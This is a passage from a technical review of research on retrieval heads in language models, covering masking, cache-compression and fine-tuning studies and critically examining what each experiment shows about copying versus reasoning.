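Wu and colleagues show two GSM8K solutions that Mistral generated with 100 retrieval heads masked. In the first problem, Mishka buys three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes, at $16.50, $22.50 and $42 a pair. The total is $243, but the model's answer was $125. In the second problem, about James's sprints, the correct answer is 540 metres, but the model's was 360.

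| Problem | What the model wrote | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 3 × 16.5 = 59.10 | Both numbers are right, but the product is 49.50 |
| Clothes | 3 × 22 = 66 | The price has lost its 50 cents; the product is right |
| Clothes | 59 + 66 = 125 | The shoes are missing, and so are 10 cents; the sum is right |
| Sprints | 60 metres in each session | The 60 metres are for one sprint |
| Sprints | 6 sessions a week with 1 sprint each | There are 3 sessions with 3 sprints each |
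| Sprints | 6 × 1 × 60 = 360 | Nothing, given the wrong inputs |

Most of the error in the first answer comes from the missing shoes, which should have added $126. The lost 50 cents took away another $1.50, the miscalculation added $9.60, and rounding removed the last 10 cents. The model copied most of the trouser price and never mentioned the shoes, so Wu and colleagues aren't quite right that it made up both prices. The partial price and the omission both resemble the incomplete answers in the needle test.

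The wrong product is harder to explain as a retrieval failure, because the model had correctly written "3" and "16.5" immediately before it. Perhaps the model also needs retrieval heads to read numbers a few tokens back, or masking 100 heads damages multiplication in a more general way. Gema and colleagues provide some evidence on this in their 2026 study of non-literal retrieval. They disabled heads selected by what the heads write, and the models' accuracy on simple sums such as 47 + 23 did not change. But those are mostly different heads (in Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten are also in the top ten by needle score), and multiplying a decimal is a harder calculation.

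In James's case, the arithmetic is correct but the inputs are wrong. Wu and colleagues say that the model missed the condition about 3 sprints, 3 times a week. But the model wrote in its first step that James runs 3 times a week, and two steps later it changed this to 6 sessions. It may have failed to refer back to its own earlier line, which would fit the view that the heads only deliver input. It may instead have retrieved both 3s and added them when it should have multiplied, which would be a reasoning error and would count against that view. The printed solution is consistent with both explanations.

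Mistral gets more than half of the GSM8K problems wrong with every head intact, so it might have failed these two without masking. Wu and colleagues don't show its solutions to them with no heads masked or with 100 random heads masked. They present the two solutions as common kinds of failure but don't count how often each kind occurred. The examples make it plausible that masking causes the model to misread questions, but they can't show that misreading accounts for the fall in accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%.

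### Short prompts and the authors' own claim

The questions about Mishka and James are 45 and 25 words long, whereas the needle tests that identified the heads used texts of at least 1,000 tokens. The GSM8K result therefore concerns how a model refers back over a short distance, to the question or its own previous lines, rather than how it reasons over a long document.

Other heads don't seem to take over even when the information is so close, which makes the result more surprising in one respect. Some paraphrasing examples in the same paper also suggest this. Wu and colleagues asked the model to reword a single sentence about an invented place, "Virelia's Crescent Lake". The model kept the name and the meaning with 100 random heads masked, but wrote about a waterfall at "Vire's Crest" with 100 retrieval heads masked. The model apparently uses these heads, which were chosen for copying across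 thousands of tokens, to copy across a dozen as well.

Wu and colleagues make a limited claim about reasoning. In the 2024 preprint, they wrote that the masked model becomes "blind" to important information in the question. In the published version, they contrast retrieval heads with induction heads and say that retrieval heads redirect information "without directly executing inference programs". This is close to the shared-bottleneck claim, though they leave a fuller study of the relationship to later work. Their scores on GSM8K, and on MMLU with 50 heads masked, are consistent with this view.

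They also state that the heads carry intermediate results from one step of the reasoning to the next. The experiment doesn't test this separately, because masking a head cuts off its access to both the question and the model's own earlier steps. A more selective intervention could block a head's attention to the question but not to the earlier steps. Li and colleagues used a similar technique, blocking only the attention paths from the evidence to the question and the answer. This caused a large drop in accuracy on needle tests, but they didn't apply it to chains of thought.

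## Which heads long reasoning chains depend on

The GSM8K problems in the Mistral experiment take only a few lines to solve, and masking a head removed everything it contributed, not just its access to the question. Later researchers studied longer chains with more selective tests. In a study of counting, they checked whether a model listing items from a long text can still find the next one. In a study of memory use, they left every head running but limited how far back it could attend.

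### Finding the next record

The counting study, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, was published in September 2026. Its prompts hide records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" in a long series of essays, and the model has to count the records. It either answers at once or first writes a chain of thought, which usually lists the records one by one. On texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens with up to 20 records, Qwen3-8B gave the right total 45.3% of the time without a chain of thought and 96.5% with one. For Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 29.2% and 79.4%.

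When the model answers immediately, some heads spread their attention over many records just before it writes the total, a pattern the researchers call broad retrieval. When it writes a list, some heads attend mainly to the next record, which they call targeted retrieval.

They defined a score for each pattern. Let $m_{hj}$ be the attention that head $h$ gives to record $j$ just before the answer, $M_h$ its total attention to all $N$ records, and $p_{hj} = m_{hj}/M_h$ the share of that total on record $j$. The broad score is

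$$B_h = \frac{M_h \, e^{H_h}}{N}, \qquad H_h = -\sum_{j} p_{hj} \log p_{hj}$$

The term $e^{H_h}$ is the effective number of records the head attends to. The targeted score $T_h$ is the share of the head's attention on the next record to be listed, measured just before the model lists it and averaged over the list.

Suppose a text has four records and two heads each put 0.6 of their attention on records. The first head divides that attention equally among the four, so its effective number of records is 4 and its broad score is 0.6. The second puts all of it on one record, so its broad score is 0.15. If that record is the next one to be listed, the second head has a targeted score of 0.6, compared with 0.15 for the first.

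Unlike the needle score, both scores add up a head's attention over a whole record, whether or not its strongest attention falls on the exact token the model is about to write. Listing a city still means copying its name, so many needle-scored heads probably do well on the targeted score too, but the results apply to needle-scored heads only as far as the two groups overlap.

The researchers ranked heads on one set of prompts and disabled the top ones on another. In the targeted-retrieval test, they disabled the top 128 of Qwen's 1,152 heads and the top 6 of the 56 Gemma heads that can attend to the whole text. For each prompt, they used three sets of layer-matched random heads as the control. In the broad-retrieval test, they zeroed the heads only at the last token before the answer. In the targeted test, they disabled the heads from just before the last record in the list until the model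 finished.

| Model and way of answering | Heads disabled | Measure | Selected heads | Layer-matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, at once | 32 | Change in the total, relative to the true count | 54.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, at once | 6 | Change in the total, relative to the true count | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen, with a list | 128 | Rise in failures to list the next record | 60 points | 10 points |
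| Gemma, with a list | 6 | Rise in failures to list the next record | 80 points | 6.7 points |
| Qwen, with a list | 128 | Rise in wrong totals | 100 points | 36.7 points |
| Gemma, with a list | 6 | Rise in wrong totals | 100 points | 56.7 points |

The prompts in the first two rows had at most five records. Before the ablation, Qwen counted correctly on 87 of 100 and Gemma on 63, so accuracy could still fall. The targeted test used ten lists per model. Qwen found the last record in all ten lists with its heads intact and in four with the selected heads disabled, which is the rise of 60 points. Gemma found it in eight lists before and none after. The samples are small, but the differences from disabling random heads are large.

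In the targeted test, finding the next record is a better measure than the total because it comes directly after the heads are disabled. The total depends on everything the model writes afterwards, and disabling even random heads damaged it a lot.

### What the counting heads do

Gemma relies heavily on head 5 in layer 30. With only that head disabled, the model got one in ten next records right. The same head is also among Gemma's six strongest for broad retrieval, so the groups of "broad" and "targeted" heads overlap, at least in this model. The same head can attend to many records or to one, depending on what the model is doing.

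Qwen has many more spare heads. With the top 64 disabled, it still found the next record in at least nine out of ten lists. After smaller ablations, heads in later layers seemed to attend more to the next record, possibly compensating for the disabled heads, but nobody has tested whether this is what preserves accuracy.

With those 64 heads disabled, however, Qwen never gave the right total, even when it found the last record. With 64 random heads disabled, it gave the right total 86.7% of the time. The model may also need those 64 heads to read its own list, which would be a simpler explanation than the heads doing the counting.

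Another experiment makes this plausible. The researchers kept a finished list in place and erased the model's internal states either for the original records or for its chain of thought. Erasing the records left accuracy unchanged at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while erasing the chain of thought reduced it to 1% and 15%. So by the time the model writes the total, it takes the count from its own text. Many of these lists are numbered, so it may only have to copy the last number. With unnumbered lists, erasing the records lowered Qwen's accuracy from 100% to 91%, and erasing the list lowered it to 12%.

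The researchers also tested what determines which record comes next. They replaced the model's internal states for, for example, the fifth item in the list with those for the sixth. If those states direct the search, the model should skip a record and continue with the seventh. Qwen did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the researchers put an item's own states back.

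This fits the view that retrieval heads deliver input. What they fetch seems to depend on information stored at the items already listed. But this doesn't prove that the model keeps an abstract counter. The transplanted states also contain the name of the sixth city, so the model could find the record that follows that city in the text.

When the experiment was repeated with the models' built-in reasoning mode switched off and an instruction to write a bulleted list, the results were weaker for Qwen. Disabling the selected heads raised its rate of wrong totals by 30 percentage points more than disabling random heads did, with a 95% interval from 0 to 60. For Gemma, the difference was 76.7 points.

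The study is good evidence that some heads find the next item during a chain of thought, but it provides much less evidence about reasoning in general, because counting this way requires almost nothing except finding records and keeping track of position.

### An early attempt to score reasoning

Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to choose heads by their importance for reasoning from the start. In *Not All Heads Matter*, they wanted to shrink the KV cache by giving important heads more space than others. They argued that the needle score doesn't measure reasoning and is zero for most heads, which makes it hard to divide the space.

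Their method, HeadKV, uses a needle with a reasoning step and two possible answers. In one example the text gives the ages of John and Mary and the favourite thing of each, and the question asks for the favourite thing of the younger one. The score then adds up the head's attention to the correct answer:

$$S_h = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i}{N}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the token with the } i\text{-th highest attention is in the correct answer}]$$

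Here $N$ is the length of the answer, $t$ counts the tokens the model writes, and $a_i$ is the head's $i$-th highest attention weight at step $t$. A head therefore gets partial credit even if its strongest attention is elsewhere.

Using this score instead of the needle score improved results slightly. With an average cache of 128 tokens per head, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 32.00 on six question-answering datasets, compared with 30.38 for the needle score and 32.90 for the full cache. Fu and colleagues also tried the new formula with the old needles, which gave 31.04. About 0.7 points of the improvement therefore came from the formula and 1.0 from the reasoning examples. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the total improvement was 0.4 points.

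The "retrieval-reasoning" score also measures less reasoning than its name implies. A head gets credit for attending to John's favourite thing but not to the ages, which the model has to compare. A head that only fetches the answer after other components have worked out who is younger could therefore get a top score. Fu and colleagues do note that their heads overlap with the ordinary retrieval heads.

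### Learning which heads need the full cache

*Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) describes RLKV, a method that chooses heads by whether the model still solves problems. RLKV is meant for models trained to write long chains of thought, which need a large KV cache. On a set of programming tasks, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote 3,341 tokens on average, compared with 439 for the ordinary chat version.

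RLKV gives each head a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. The head computes its output twice, once with access to all earlier tokens and once with access only to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones. The gate $\alpha$ mixes the two:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{local attention}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the head works normally, and at $\alpha = 0$ it can't attend to any tokens in the middle. Training changes only the gates, not the model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, four attention heads share each set of keys and values, so one gate controls four heads, and "head" refers to a larger unit here than in the masking experiments.

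To find the right gates, Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and adjusts itself according to a reward. For each mathematics problem $q$ the model writes $G = 4$ solutions $o_1, \dots, o_4$, and each gets a reward $r_i$ depending on whether its final answer is correct. The method compares each reward with the average for that problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

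If three solutions are right and one is wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right solutions then get $A = 0.58$ and the wrong one gets $A = -1.73$. Training looks for the gates that maximise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{L H}\sum_{l,h}\alpha_{l,h}$$

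where $\rho_i$ is the probability of solution $i$ under the new gates divided by its probability under the old ones, and $L$ and $H$ are the numbers of layers and of gates per layer. The first part makes right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, and the clipping prevents very large changes in one step. The second part is a penalty on open gates. A gate stays open only if closing it costs enough correct answers to outweigh the penalty.

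The penalty can easily outweigh the reward, because it acts on every gate constantly, while rewards become rare once the model starts to fail. Du and colleagues therefore trained each model only on 3,000 problems that it could already solve. They also multiplied the penalty weight $\beta$ by $e^{\bar r} - 1$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward, and switched the penalty off when $\bar r$ fell to about half or below. The multiplier is 1.12 when three of four solutions are right and 1.72 when all four are.

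After training, the researchers ranked the heads by their gates. They kept the full cache for the top heads, which they call reasoning-critical heads, and only the first 16 and last 64 tokens for the rest. The ranking is fixed for the whole solution, although the heads that matter may change from token to token.

### The "retrieval heads" in the comparison

Du and colleagues compare their heads with "retrieval heads" and cite Wu and colleagues for the term, but they didn't use the needle score. Their retrieval heads come from *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the gate that RLKV uses. *DuoAttention* defines retrieval heads as those that "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks".

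They found these heads by hiding ten random passkeys of 32 words each in a long text and having the model recite all ten at the end. Training adjusted the gates to keep the model's final internal state close to that of the unrestricted model on the passkey tokens, again with a penalty on open gates. The task is verbatim copying, as in a needle test. But this method selects any head whose output matters for copying and changes when the head loses access to distant tokens, including heads that never attend most strongly to the word being copied.

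Xiao and colleagues' method also selects many more heads than the needle-score threshold, which only 3% to 6% of heads pass. To match the unrestricted model on needle tests, they kept the full cache for 25% of heads in a Llama 2 model and 50% in a Llama 3 model. RLKV's results therefore don't directly show how needle-scored heads compare with reasoning-critical ones.

### Reasoning-critical, retrieval and random heads

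Du and colleagues tested three models. Llama-3.1-8B-R1 and Qwen-2.5-7B-R1 were trained to reason using solutions from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen-3-4B-Thinking is a reasoning model from the Qwen team. The table shows accuracy when 60% of the heads have only the local cache. Math500 and AIME24 are sets of harder mathematics problems, and MBPP is a set of programming tasks.

| Model | Task | Full cache for all heads | Reasoning-critical heads kept | Retrieval heads kept | Difference |
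|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-R1 | GSM8K | 89.2 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 1.7 |
| | Math500 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 | 9.0 |
| | AIME24 | 36.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| | MBPP | 62.6 | 51.8 | 40.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-R1 | GSM8K | 89.1 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 26.0 |
| | Math500 | 87.8 | 71.4 | 56.4 | 15.0 |
| | AIME24 | 43.3 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| | MBPP | 63.2 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.1 | 90.8 | 89.6 | 1.2 |
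| | Math500 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 53.8 | 21.8 |
| | AIME24 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 3.3 | 26.7 |
| | MBPP | 81.2 | 55.2 | 39.8 | 15.4 |

Keeping the reasoning-critical heads worked consistently better across tasks than keeping the retrieval heads, but not at every level of compression. The 13.3-point difference on AIME24 is only four problems, because the test has 30. With 80% of heads restricted, all the methods did badly, and on Qwen-3-4B-Thinking keeping the retrieval heads gave better results on GSM8K (25.2 against 18.7) and Math500 (23.6 against 13.2).

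In a second test, the only one to include random heads, Du and colleagues reversed the order and restricted heads from the top of each ranking, so the heads ranked most important lost access to distant tokens first. In the Llama model and Qwen-2.5-7B-R1, accuracy fell much faster when they restricted reasoning-critical heads than when they restricted retrieval or random heads. In Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, restricting reasoning-critical heads had about the same effect as restricting retrieval heads. Du and colleagues present these results as curves and don't quantify the differences. Their 2025 preprint covered only the first two models, so the exception appeared only after they added Qwen-3-4B-Thinking.

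The kinds of failure differed too. Du and colleagues looked at problems that the model solves with a full cache and sorted the new failures into three types:

- repetitive errors, in which the model writes the same phrase over and over
- incorrect errors, in which it reaches a wrong answer
- overlength errors, in which it keeps reasoning until it runs out of space

Restricting retrieval heads mostly caused overlength errors, while restricting reasoning-critical heads caused repetition and wrong answers. Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was again an exception, on Math500 and MBPP with 80% of heads restricted.

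Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning-critical heads are distinct from retrieval heads and keep a chain of thought consistent. The different errors seem to support this, but they could also come from different amounts of damage. Badly damaged models often repeat themselves, and in two of the three models, restricting reasoning-critical heads did more damage than restricting retrieval heads. It would be fairer to restrict enough retrieval heads to cause the same loss of accuracy and then compare the errors.

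The accuracy scores have a similar problem. RLKV selects heads that keep solutions correct when the other heads have a local cache, and the benchmarks measure almost exactly that. Heads selected for reciting passkeys would be unlikely to do equally well. The methods also train the gates differently. RLKV uses rewards for the model's own solutions, while the passkey method compares internal states on a fixed text. Without a version of RLKV trained on passkeys, one can't tell how much of the advantage comes from the reasoning task and how much from the training method.

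Results for KVZip, another method, suggest that the choice of copying method matters. KVZip ranks cached information by how important it is for reproducing the context, so it also relies on a form of copying. On Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, with 60% of heads restricted, KVZip did better than RLKV on MBPP (63.8 against 55.2) and slightly better on GSM8K, but worse on Math500 (71.2 against 75.6) and AIME24. RLKV did better on all four tasks in the other two models, though by only a point on MBPP in Qwen-2.5-7B-R1.

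### What restricting a head measures

Unlike a masked head, a restricted head in RLKV still reads nearby tokens and writes a result. If a head did an essential part of a multiplication using two numbers from the same line, RLKV could give it a gate of zero, because the head would work just as well with only the local cache. A high gate means that the head needs distant tokens, but the gate doesn't measure everything the head contributes.

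In a long solution, most of the distant text is the model's own reasoning. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and the model has written 2,000 tokens of its solution. A head restricted to the first 16 tokens and the last 64 cannot attend to 84 tokens of the question and 1,936 tokens of earlier reasoning, so 96% of the text it misses is the model's own. In the passkey task, by contrast, everything the model needs is in the prompt. The two methods may favour heads that retrieve from different places.

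A side experiment by Du and colleagues shows how much accuracy depends on access to earlier tokens. They restricted the same share of heads in the Llama model but let those heads see more of the text. With no restriction, accuracy on Math500 was 80.8.

| Tokens visible to restricted heads | 60% of heads restricted | 80% of heads restricted |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 and last 64 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| First 32 and last 128 | 80.4 | 55.6 |
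| First 64 and last 256 | 79.2 | 64.6 |

With 80% of heads restricted, the larger window recovered 24 of the 40 lost points. Much of what the model was missing must therefore have been within a few hundred tokens, or near the start of the question. We would expect this if the heads deliver earlier results to the current step. But the same heads could also process what they read, since a head that combines two distant numbers would also need access to them.

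The term "reasoning-critical" is accurate in the limited sense that these heads need access to distant text while the model reasons, and the model fails when they lose it. Keeping these heads also worked better than keeping retrieval heads outside mathematics. On law exam questions, for example, the Llama model scored 20.6 with the reasoning-critical heads kept and 13.0 with the retrieval heads kept. That suggests the heads are useful for long answers on any subject.

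### Retrieval gets worse after reasoning

Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, found that reasoning makes retrieval worse. They gave models a long table of numbered keys, each with a random string as its value. In the direct version of the task, the prompt names the key. In the other version, the model has to solve a mathematics problem to find the key before it can look up the value.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

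| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after reasoning | After reasoning, with the key supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| ProLong-8B-512K | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

The models solved most of the mathematics problems, so wrong keys explain little of the drop, which Whitecross and Rahimi call "lost in thought". To look for another cause, they took cases where the model had found the right key and stopped it as it began to look up the value. They then inserted the key and the exact characters that precede the value in the table, so the model only had to copy what came next. It often still failed, as the last column shows. In one example, Qwen3-8B invented the same wrong value with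 and without this help.

Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the text written during reasoning distracts the model because that text resembles what the model has to find. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, since R1-Distill-Llama-8B did much worse in the reasoning version than in the direct one despite writing about 2,000 fewer tokens. It did worse partly because it often never attempted the lookup.

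This result is compatible with the counting study, in which a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy. Counting ten records at once is hard, and listing them splits the task into ten easier lookups. Looking up one value is already a single step, so reasoning doesn't simplify it in this way and only lowers accuracy. Accuracy can also fall in long lists, because small error rates compound over many lookups.

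A chain of thought therefore increases the number of lookups and can make each one less reliable. This may also help explain why masking retrieval heads hurts more when a model reasons about a supplied text, since the masking may weaken a process that was already close to failing. Whitecross and Rahimi didn't examine attention heads, so it is still unknown whether retrieval heads attend to the wrong place after a stretch of reasoning, or attend to the right place but have less influence on the output.

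Lookup errors after reasoning can largely be fixed by training a model to mark the points where it needs something from the context, and restricting it at those points to tokens that continue an exact match with earlier text. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on these lookups from 23.0% to 97.6% in shorter prompts and from 7.5% to 86.3% in longer ones. Training accounts for much of the gain, since a version trained the same way but free to write any token averaged 72.1% across all lengths, compared with 92.8% for the full method. The gap of about 20 points between the two versions shows how often a model that has reasoned correctly and marked the need to copy still copies the wrong text.

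## Multi-hop questions and source citation after fine-tuning

A model can also answer a multi-hop question without writing out any steps, in which case it has to combine the facts internally. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, studied retrieval heads in this setting. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on several kinds of data and compared which heads copy the answer in each fine-tuned model. They also included a citation task, where the model has to recognise a paraphrase before it can copy anything.

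### Three tasks and their artificial versions

Both models were built for texts of about 8,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues extended this to 32,000 by adjusting how the models encode position and then training them on long examples. In the main experiments they changed only the attention heads. The three tasks were:

- MDQA: single-hop questions, such as the name of Don Quixote's horse, where one paragraph among many contains the answer ("Rocinante").
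- MuSiQue: three-hop questions, where each fact is needed to find the next.
- SummHay Citation: given ten documents and a statement, the model has to name the two documents that support it, for example "[24][27]".

Writing and labeling long examples like these by hand takes a lot of time, so developers often train on synthetic ones. Zhao and colleagues changed how realistic the relevant facts were and how varied the surrounding text was. At one extreme, a language model wrote both. At the other, the facts were simplified, often with invented names, and the surrounding text was filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue."

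They also made symbolic versions that contain almost no ordinary language. The symbolic MuSiQue data consists of small dictionaries with random four-letter names, and a typical question asks for the TZAM of the UDPB of the ERQG of KVTJ. The model has to look up ERQG in the dictionary KVTJ, which gives FQDR, then UDPB in FQDR, which gives BPUG, and then TZAM in BPUG, which gives the answer, XDPW. For single-hop questions they used the key-value lookups of Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2025), who had found in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks* that training on such lookups improves retrieval and reasoning in longer texts.

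The table shows Llama's F1 scores (from 0 to 1) on the real tasks after each kind of training.

| Training data | Single-hop | MuSiQue | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Best synthetic set | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Most realistic synthetic set | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

Realism was a poor predictor of which synthetic data would work. On single-hop questions, the most realistic data gave the worst result, well below that of random key-value pairs. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for an explanation in the attention heads.

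### Adapting the retrieval score

For the two question-answering tasks, they kept the copying rule of Wu and colleagues but applied it to the answer rather than the whole needle. On MuSiQue, this means only the last of the three hops counts. The model never writes down the first two facts, so finding them does not add to a head's score.

Citation needs another rule, because the model writes only document numbers. A head that copies "24" from the document's label may have nothing to do with recognising that document 24 is relevant. Zhao and colleagues therefore added an insight score, named after the benchmark's term for a summary point:

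$$S_h = \mathbf{1}\big(|G_h \cap f^*| > 0\big)$$

Here $G_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, and $f^*$ is the text that supports the statement. Taken literally, the formula requires an exact match, but the rule only makes sense without that requirement because the supporting text rarely contains the document numbers. A head then scores 1 on an example if its strongest attention falls on the supporting text at least once while the model writes its answer, and 0 otherwise.

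They averaged each score over held-out examples and counted every head with an average above zero. Wu and colleagues used a much higher threshold of 0.1. MuSiQue had 400 examples, a tenth of them held out, so a head could qualify by copying a single token in one of 40 questions. Many of these "scoring heads" would not count as retrieval heads under the original definition.

### More shared heads, better answers

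After training on real MuSiQue data, Llama had 129 scoring heads, about one in eight of its heads, and an F1 of 0.45. After training on realistic facts surrounded by filler, it had 112 scoring heads and an F1 of 0.41. With simplified facts and filler, it had 74 and an F1 of 0.33. Better training data seems to go with more scoring heads, except that the fully symbolic data produced 100 scoring heads and an F1 of only 0.32.

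Which heads are involved may matter more than how many. Zhao and colleagues measured recall, the share of the real-data model's scoring heads that also score in the synthetic-data model, and correlated it with F1 on the real task. The table below shows the published rank correlations. The last column comes from a repeat in which they trained all of Llama, including the feed-forward layers.

| Task | Llama, attention only | Mistral, attention only | Llama, all parts |
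|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MuSiQue | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Citation | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Each of these correlations is based on six to nine models, including the real-data model. That model's recall is 1 by definition and its F1 is usually the best, so including it raises the correlation. Without it, the first column becomes about −0.12, 0.60 and 1.00, and the MuSiQue value in the last column falls from 0.36 to −0.03. The citation result in the main experiment remains strong, since five models would fall into exactly the right order by chance only once in 120 times. In that experiment, no relationship remains for single-hop questions.

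A more serious problem is that Zhao and colleagues scored each model on held-out examples of its own kind of training data, using dictionaries for the symbolic-data model and ordinary paragraphs for the real-data model. A head might score on one and not the other because the texts differ, even if training had affected it in the same way. Low recall could therefore mean that the synthetic data is too unlike the real task, which would also explain the low F1. Separating the effects of training from the effects of the test text would require scoring all the models on the same real examples.

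The 2024 preprint also overstated the overlap. It described Llama's scoring heads on synthetic question-answering data as strict subsets of those on real data. But in the tests with all parts trained, its recall figures for these tasks match the ratio of the two head counts, which doesn't measure whether the heads are the same. For example, one synthetic MuSiQue set gave 77 scoring heads and the real data gave 135, and the preprint lists a recall of 0.57, which is 77 divided by 135. The published table has 0.50, or about 68 shared heads, so about nine of the 77 score only on the synthetic data. The overlap is still large in the main experiments, where the published appendix shows that at least 76% of Llama's synthetic-data heads also score on real data. In Mistral, many synthetic sets produced far more scoring heads than the real data did, so worse data doesn't always produce fewer heads.

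### Copying an answer and finding the evidence

If one fixed set of heads did all retrieval, the same heads should score highly on every task. Zhao and colleagues tested this by treating the scores of all heads in a model as one long vector and computing the cosine similarity between tasks:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_h u_h v_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h u_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h v_h^2}}$$

Scores are never negative, so the similarity ranges from 0, when no head scores above 0 on both tasks, to 1, when the two tasks' scores are proportional. For example, if three heads score 0.8, 0.4 and 0 on one task and 0.4, 0.8 and 0 on the other, the similarity is 0.8.

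| Heads compared | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop and MuSiQue | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Single-hop and citation (copying the number) | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MuSiQue and citation (copying the number) | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Single-hop and citation (insight) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| MuSiQue and citation (insight) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Citation: copying the number and insight | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The similarity of 0.84 is based only on the copying of the final answer, which is the same step in simple and multi-hop questions. It doesn't show that the same heads do all the work in both tasks. Other heads might find the first two facts, or the same heads might find them at an earlier point, and the similarity would be the same either way.

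The last row is the most informative because both sets of scores come from the same model doing the same task. Most of the other comparisons are between models with different fine-tuning, so some of the difference could come from the training. In the last row, the insight heads, which read the supporting text, hardly overlap with the heads that copy the document's number. The insight heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the copying heads are spread over the last two-thirds of the model. The two scoring rules differ, which could account for part of the gap but is unlikely to explain a similarity as low as 0.08.

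This is good evidence against a universal set of retrieval heads. It also suggests that some heads locate the relevant passage and others copy the string needed for the answer. A needle test whose answer appears verbatim in the context would mainly find the copying heads.

The insight heads matter for citation. Zhao and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring heads for each task, using the insight score for citation, and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random heads, over three draws. Masking ten of the selected heads caused a sharp drop on every task. Masking ten random heads lowered F1 by less than 0.05 or not at all, except in Llama on single-hop questions. For MuSiQue, this agrees with the *DeCoRe* result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct without this fine-tuning. A crossed test is still missing, one that masks the insight heads and measures question answering, then masks the copying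 heads and measures citation. A double dissociation would show that the two groups have different functions, which similarity scores alone can't establish.

Citing sources for a summary point is also only part of writing a summary with citations. The task comes from *Summary of a Haystack* (Laban, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), in which a model reads about 100 documents and writes a summary of 200 to 300 words with citations. The paper gives separate scores for covering the expected points and for citing the right documents. When given all the documents, Claude 3 Opus scored 76.2 for coverage and 22.3 for citation, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 57.9 and 5.5. A model can evidently find most of the points and still fail to cite their sources. Zhao and colleagues kept only the citation part and supplied the point in the prompt, so their results don't show which heads a model needs to choose the points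 or write them up.

### Copying head activity from a better model

Llama models fine-tuned on synthetic data share many scoring heads with the one fine-tuned on real data but still do worse. The shared heads may work better after training on real data. This is plausible because in *VERA* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B raised the average score of its top 5% of heads by about 25% on a multi-hop dataset.

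To test the idea directly, Zhao and colleagues used cross-model activation patching, a method from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. It works in three steps:

1. Run the better model on a prompt and save the output of certain heads.
2. Run the weaker model on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the weaker model's answers improve.

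Prakash and colleagues had applied this to remembering which object is in which box. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and versions fine-tuned on arithmetic 82%. Patching only the group of heads that fetches the object's name raised the original model to the accuracy of the fine-tuned ones.

Zhao and colleagues patched equal numbers of three kinds of heads from the real-data model into each synthetic-data model: heads that score in both models (shared heads), heads that score only in the real-data model (real-only heads), and random heads. They conclude that patching the shared heads works best. The table shows the results for Llama on both question-answering tasks, with the best patched score in bold. The real-data model scored 0.82 on single-hop questions and 0.45 on MuSiQue.

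| Task and training data | Heads patched | Before | Shared | Real-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop, symbolic | 71 | 0.48 | **0.73** | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Single-hop, simplified facts, varied text | 61 | 0.49 | **0.66** | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Single-hop, simplified facts, filler | 74 | 0.47 | **0.71** | 0.70 | 0.53 |
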